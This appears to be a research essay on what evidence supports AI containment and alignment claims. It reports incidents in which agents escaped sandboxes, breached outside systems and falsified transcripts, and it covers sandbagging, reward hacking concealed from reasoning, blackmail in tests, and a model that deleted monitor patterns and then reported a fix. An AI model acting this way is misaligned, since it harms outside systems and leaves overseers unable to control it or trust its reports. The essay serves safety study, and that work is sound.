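These results matter for containment because attackers often escape an enclosure through memory errors. If engineers could prove that the software around a model had none, they would prevent a whole class of escapes. But a library that never crashes can still do what an intruder asks, and the proofs don't cover several other ways an enclosure can fail.

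One weakness of a containment proof is that its specification may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing the specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. People are not very good at writing specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write code together with proofs about it, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. For an enclosure, someone might prove that no file larger than a megabyte can leave but forget to limit the number of files.

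A proof about a firewall's code also doesn't cover misconfiguration, such as an engineer opening a connection for an afternoon and forgetting to close it. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident says that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which may look harmless to the person making it. Hardware is another gap, because the proofs are about a model of the processor, and a real chip can have design faults or leak information through its timing or power use.

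Containment also depends on people, because a capable system might persuade or deceive whoever holds the passwords into using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July incident, one agent suggested sending a polite email to the owner of an outside dataset to ask for access, and another agent rejected the idea as social engineering. The second agent's objection was the only barrier in that exchange, and no proof about software would have covered the owner's reply. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting who communicates with the system and by requiring two people to approve anything important. It can test these safeguards the way companies test their staff with fake phishing emails, though success against amateurish fakes would prove little about a very persuasive model.

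### The incident of July 2026

The incident at OpenAI is the best test so far of how reliable ordinary containment evidence is. The company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, with some of their safeguards switched off. It had "tested and validated" the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

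METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. They also got into systems belonging to users of two other companies.

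OpenAI had plenty of warning:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the agents, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- **July 5:** After the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and in the process cleared the message board. Testing resumed on July 7.
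- **July 8:** The agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **July 11 to 13:** They broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **July 19 and 20:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems and connected it to the break-in.

It took about eight weeks from the first observation, and more than three from the June alert, to recognize what was going on. Better sensors alone would not have fixed this, because people had seen the message board but the news hadn't reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. A developer that offers monitoring as evidence of containment therefore has to show that the alarm works, who gets the alert and how quickly, and whether that person can and will stop the run.

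The sandbox tests had failed to predict any of this, apparently for several reasons. The agents used previously unknown flaws, which a check against known attacks would have missed. There were also a great many agents, which made it more likely that at least one would find a way out. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, ten human-led trials have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the hole, while 1,200 independent agents have a 70 percent chance. Once the agents can communicate, any agent that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

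They were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox. Melo and colleagues want to limit running time for theoretical reasons, and this finding adds a practical one. A containment test should also match real use in the number of agents, the running time and how frustrating the tasks are, since a short test with solvable tasks would probably have missed the probing.

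Proofs like the October ones would have helped only partly, because the agents created their first message board using access that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, without exploiting a software flaw.

Stopping the agents was also slow. On July 20 responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found and shut down another checkpoint from that family. Cleaning up was just as difficult. Axios reports that on July 19 a different model, in a separate test, found key material left over from the agents' earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

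The records of what an agent did may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that they appeared to have run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, a developer should keep at least one log that the agent cannot write to and compare it with the transcript.

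In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and locked away the research model's weights. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company demanding more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. In experiments after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These findings are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. On a crude reading, a hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven attackers out of 700, which could be enough if one found a way out and told the others.

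### The standard that followed

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out a new rule for higher-risk research work. Taking over one workload or supporting service must not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks. The rule assumes that intruders will get into some component, whereas the old approach relied on keeping them out of each one.

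An auditor can check the single-compromise rule directly by giving a tester complete control of each component in turn and seeing whether the tester can get any further. A system with 40 components needs 40 such tests. But the July agents combined several flaws, and testing combinations takes far more work, since 40 components make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. The rule is a sensible minimum, but a system could pass all 40 tests and still be breached by an attacker who takes over two components at once.

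This is why OpenAI's technical report also calls for several overlapping, independent controls. If two barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If both run the same software, one flaw may defeat them together, leaving the chance close to 1 in 100. So a developer that lists five layers of protection hasn't shown much until it also shows that they don't share code, passwords or administrators. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, and controls to prevent a workload from changing its own boundaries.

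In June, staff who were unsure let the test continue. OpenAI now expects the teams that receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its system flagging a problem, so the whole process might take an hour. That would be much faster than eight weeks, although more than 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

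Much of this still describes what OpenAI intends or has designed, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to break the system. The company plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously, because a change to the system can invalidate an earlier guarantee. This seems necessary, since the models may find holes that human testers miss. But a model with bad aims could find a hole and not report it, so the developer also needs other testers, and needs to plant a few holes to check whether the model reports them.

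In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try just as hard to find vulnerabilities. The outcome is less certain than that suggests, because defenders will have better models too, but they still have to close every route an agent could use to escape. At the very least, a developer can't reuse a containment result for a model that is much better at hacking than the one it tested.

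## Showing that a system is aligned

As agents get better at escaping containment, safety depends more on whether they try to. A developer who says they won't try is making a claim about propensity, which means what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### What the claim has to cover

A claim of alignment is a prediction about situations that nobody has observed yet. It must cover cases where misbehaviour would benefit the system and go undetected, such as when an agent could use a password it found to finish an otherwise impossible task and the server keeps no logs. Good conduct elsewhere is weak evidence about these cases. Similarly, a clean record from a fully enclosed system is weak evidence about its aims.

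A system's expected harm over a year is the sum of n(s) × m(s) × h(s) over every kind of situation s, where n is how often the system encounters the situation, m is how likely it is to misbehave there, and h is how much harm follows if it does. Tests estimate m, but only for the situations the testers chose. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year, and in ten of them it could switch off its own monitoring unnoticed. If it does so all ten times and otherwise behaves perfectly, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 1 percent chance of including any of the ten. Testers therefore have to search for such situations or create them.

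The developer also has to say which kind of misalignment it is ruling out. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no dangerous goals that it pursued coherently, but the company had seen the model do things it shouldn't to complete difficult tasks. An agent that cuts corners under pressure often doesn't try to hide it, so the right test will expose it, but an agent with a long-term plan has a reason to behave well in every test it recognises.

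### Behavioural tests and staged temptations

The most direct evidence comes from giving a model many tasks and grading what it does. AI models now do much of this work. One model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions, and another grades the conversation. This works well for finding frequent habits, such as flattery, but tends to miss behaviour that needs a trigger nobody thought to include.

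To test whether a model will misbehave when doing so is useful, researchers give it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, often with the impression that nobody is watching. In such tests in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic (2026) ran a new set of simulations in the summer on models from six developers. It also cited a real case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for programmers, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code.

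Tests that tempt a model to misbehave are much less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the score then partly measures how realistic the test is. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

A developer can also spoil the test by training on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Yet training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received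 such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on this set improved the test score by the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. So a low rate of misbehaviour is much better evidence of alignment if the developer can show that the training data contained nothing like the test.

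### Written reasoning

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, can reveal a bad motive behind good behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, from a model they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. An employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorization, and it refused. A grader who saw only the refusal would have given it full marks. But the model had written in its chain of thought that its hidden goal was sabotage, and that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and earn it more autonomy to sabotage later.

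Training can teach a model to leave reward hacking out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run that was not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2 percent to about 36.4 percent.

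If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the hacks the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. Judged by how much it talked about hacking, the model would have seemed to improve greatly while its behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

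Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But the original penalty was an accident, so a policy against such penalties isn't enough. A developer that relies on written reasoning should check what its training actually rewarded and test how well the model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control of this kind, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

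### Internal activity and training records

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one associated with deception. Other tools translate the numbers into ordinary sentences. In principle, either could reveal reasoning that the model never writes down.

But these tools can raise false alarms or miss what matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) pushed models' internal activity toward honesty. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and an AI auditor using this tool wasted time on false leads. It found the real fault in 22.3 percent of its attempts, compared with 35.5 percent when it could only chat with the model.

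Training records are evidence of whether the developer taught the model to misbehave. If a programming task gives full marks to a program that cheats, a reviewer may spot the flaw before training starts or notice the cheating during training. Anthropic checks at both stages. It found and fixed many faulty tasks before training Mythos Preview, but it knows it missed others.

Some kinds of misalignment would leave no obvious trace in these records. A model may pick up a bad habit from the text it is trained on before it is taught how to behave, which is where Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from. Many harmless examples may add up to a harmful lesson. Or a model may already have bad aims and behave well in training on purpose. Anthropic worries less about the first two because it doesn't expect the resulting behaviour to be consistent or strategic. That seems reasonable, although even an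 occasional bad habit can do a lot of damage at the wrong moment.

### Testing the audit on planted flaws

An alignment audit combines several of these methods. If an audit finds no flaws, either the model has none or the audit missed them. Researchers test how well an audit works by running an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

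In Anthropic's 2025 game, the first team gave a model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it. People can play only once because they then know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested AI auditors on the same model. A single AI auditor succeeded 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and using tools to examine the model's internal activity were both key to finding the objective.

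Later games produced very different results, depending mainly on how well the flaw was hidden. Treutlein and colleagues set an easy one, in which they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 instructions. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to go through them. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent sure about each model trained for sabotage.

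On its own, the AI auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarized thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one, a model had to fix repeated crashes in a program that watches for dangerous AI behaviour. It did so by deleting the patterns the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed. An audit that publishes only average scores could easily hide such behaviour.

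The UK AI Security Institute set auditors a much harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors had to find which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests to hide what they could do. Two were. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the three models that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

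Training on a single correct worked example from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether a model was sandbagging.

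These games involve only a handful of models, but Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or a habit of flattering the user, using two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI auditor had ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 58 percent of the time with its best tool, but on the hardest group of models its average across all tools was 22.2 percent. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer that had tested its audit only on the easier models would have been far too confident in it.

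Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. The narrow training used to plant a flaw can leave clear traces inside a model, which makes the flaw easier to find than one that arose gradually. But a team that sets out to fool auditors may hide a flaw better than it would be hidden by accident. An audit's failure to find a planted flaw is more informative than its success. A developer can't use an audit that missed a planted flaw to argue that a real model has no flaw of that kind, while an audit that found one may still miss a real flaw.

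### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed investigation of misbehaviour that its audits had failed to predict. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) named Irregular as the company's testing partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

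- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to get into a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In the worst, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.
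- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It attacked neighbouring systems and got into one, but stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

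Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as bad. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it depends on Claude models judging Claude models, and Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the filter flagged.

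In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and it found two faults in the models themselves. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

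The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it to a copy that had not seen the earlier history. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only explicitly telling it that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 percent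 of replays. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed it had permission to access the company's systems. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced how often the model kept interacting with those systems from about 69 to 23 percent, and nearly all the remaining interactions only read data. A test of only whether a model holds back from real targets would therefore have misdiagnosed Opus 4.7, though it would have correctly diagnosed the other model.

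In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

The written reasoning also misled one of the company's monitors, an AI model that flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning had effectively led the monitor to treat the targets as fake. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and the actions alone didn't raise an alarm. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results disagree.

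Anthropic simulated the incidents to find out how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the share in which it tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
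| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stood out in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at staying in its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. A developer that published only one of these columns could seriously mislead readers.

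The figures for the newer models, roughly 30 percent, are also hard to interpret. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so real rates are probably lower. The newer models also did severe harm only after stating that the situation was simulated. They might have behaved well in reality, or they might do the same harm in reality whenever they mistook it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

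Anthropic admits that it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. The company did have a faint hint from training two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between runs. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

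The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released model scored 4.1. A small drop in an overall score can hide a large drop in one kind of situation, so a developer should probably investigate small drops before treating them as noise.

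### Whether tests before release can settle the matter

Better tests might have caught Mythos 5. Some critics argue that, for a sufficiently capable system, no set of tests before release could be good enough:

1. A capable misaligned system can recognise tests, or at least suspect them.
2. It gains by passing them, because developers give more access and less supervision to a system that passes.
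3. The decisive situation, in which the system could do irreversible harm and get away with it, can't be staged safely. A fake version leaves out what matters most, and in a real one, failing the test is the disaster.

If all three are true, we should expect a clean record from both an aligned system and a misaligned one that is waiting for an opportunity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, relies most on the third premise. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that developers can train and test a system only in conditions where they would survive its failure, and must then hope that the results carry over to conditions where they wouldn't. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but the first serious failure here might leave nobody to learn from it. His argument doesn't depend on the system scheming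 during tests, because he also expects some problems to first appear at dangerous levels of ability. Designing tests that the system can't recognise would therefore not resolve his objection.

On the first premise, the summer's incidents suggest that models are not very good at telling tests from reality. Mythos 5 spent most of its time on the real internet insisting that it was simulated. Researchers can also make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use. They could also adjust a model's internal activity so that it acts as though it were in real use, an idea from work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

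But poor recognition of tests isn't very reassuring. The model in the 2025 study behaved better when it thought it was in a test, while the newer Claude models did serious harm only when they thought they were in one. Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the score. Anthropic expects that more capable models may recognise tests and behave better in them.

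The second premise applies only to a system that has aims beyond its assigned task. Anthropic found no such aims in the four incidents, and no attempts to hide evidence. Its April risk update also argues from experience that earlier models were too weak to hide a consistent bad goal through months of heavy use, so if the company's training tended to produce such goals, signs of them should have appeared by now. This is a fairly strong argument about models that resemble their predecessors. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases. It also conceded that a model might decide it couldn't risk getting caught, and do nothing suspicious for many months after release. The saboteur that refused an unauthorized request in order to build trust had worked out a crude version of this strategy, but only after researchers had trained it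 to pursue sabotage.

The usual reply to the third premise is to widen a system's access in stages, so that each new opportunity for harm is only a little bigger than the last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* supports this approach. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main safeguard.

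Real opportunities for harm have also been survivable so far. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another case that was informative without any simulation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

Working in stages should catch a reckless system, which will probably do something alarming while the stakes are still fairly low. It is much less likely to catch a patient system, which would behave well until the last stage. The third premise is therefore hard to settle with behavioural evidence alone, however much a developer collects. Evidence from the system's internal activity could help, because it doesn't depend on the system misbehaving while someone is watching. But auditors who use this evidence still miss many of the flaws that researchers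 plant for them to find.

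## How much testing supports how strong a claim

If a developer tests a system ten thousand times and never sees it misbehave, that is enough only if ten thousand clean tests can show that misbehaviour is as rare as it needs to be.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other dangerous industries have used such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits has to keep reducing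 it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The aviation figure is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

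Few people have proposed a comparable limit on the risk of losing control of AI. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which argues that developers should have to show regulators that they keep risks below set limits, suggests 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control on a wide scale. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't give a time period for it. If it applied to each model and the industry released 100 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 1,000 a year.

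The computer scientist Stuart Russell is far stricter. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons from a limit of one in ten million a year for a nuclear meltdown that an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Many AI researchers think the actual risk is much higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported personal estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and more for an AI catastrophe. Russell says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10 percent risk spread over a century. If the whole 10 percent fell within one year, the multiple would be a hundred times larger, so a risk threshold is of little use unless it specifies a time period.

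Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and campaigner for AI safety, says in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that AI companies must themselves calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have approved the first nuclear test after estimating the odds that it would ignite the atmosphere. The precedent is doubtful, because accounts of it differ. The Guardian gives Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students, gives a limit about 90 times higher and calls the story apocryphal.

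The laws don't set an acceptable probability of harm either; they only define how large a harm counts as catastrophic. California and New York require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* as risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

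Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and describe the risk they will tolerate in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Some companies promise only that a new model won't add much risk compared with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that total risk can then rise gradually without anyone noticing. If ten successive models each keep this promise but add 10 percent to the risk of the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

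There are good reasons for leaving the number out. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Choosing the limit also means weighing benefits to some people against danger to others, and they think regulators have more right to do this than companies. Still, they want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, because a company that hasn't set a limit in advance can decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. They suggest using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

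Even that is difficult for loss of control. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' wording into expected harm. They produced a rough estimate for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to support a number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they abandoned expected harm and used the pace of progress instead.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system misbehaves on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it gets through n tests without misbehaving is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

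p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for large n is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound. A system with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows at a million tasks a day |
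|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every three years |

A developer can run three million short conversations fairly easily. But if each trial takes an agent a whole day, three million trials would take almost seven years, even with 1,200 agents working at once, about as many as took part in OpenAI's July incident.

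If the system fails once in 10,000 trials, the bound rises from about 300 failures a day to about 470. The developer can retrain the system to remove the fault, but then has to start counting trials from zero again, because the retraining may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software.

Staging the rare dangerous situations gives a much tighter bound on failures for the same number of tests. If ten of the million daily tasks let the system switch off its monitoring unnoticed, and it never does so in 10,000 staged trials, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to those ten tasks. The system could then still fail this way up to about once a year, not counting failures in dangerous situations that nobody thought to stage.

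Another way to reduce the number of tests is to break a disaster into steps. Nobody can run trials that end in human extinction, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends studying observable intermediate steps. Suppose that losing control requires a system to try to escape, get past its containment, and avoid detection until it is too late. If 300 clean trials of each step bound its probability at 1 in 100, the probability of all three is at most 1 in a million, after only 900 trials. The chance that a testing programme like this gets all three bounds right is at least 85 percent.

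The test results can be multiplied only if the tests of each step assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The containment test needs a system that is trying to get out, and the detection test needs one that has got out and is hiding. A developer that tests containment with a cooperative model, and detection with a clumsy one, can't multiply the results.

### What software engineers found in 1993

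Engineers have already faced this problem with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system met the standard would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

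One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that it would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

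t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting a billion more hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Confidence from other sources could make up for a shorter test, but it has to be very strong. In one example, someone willing to test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to already believe in the million-hour lifetime that the test is meant to establish.

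A developer's track record gives only limited support to claims about its next model. If n earlier products from the same process have all turned out well, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight good models would therefore support 90 percent confidence in the ninth, and less once we account for how different it is from the other eight.

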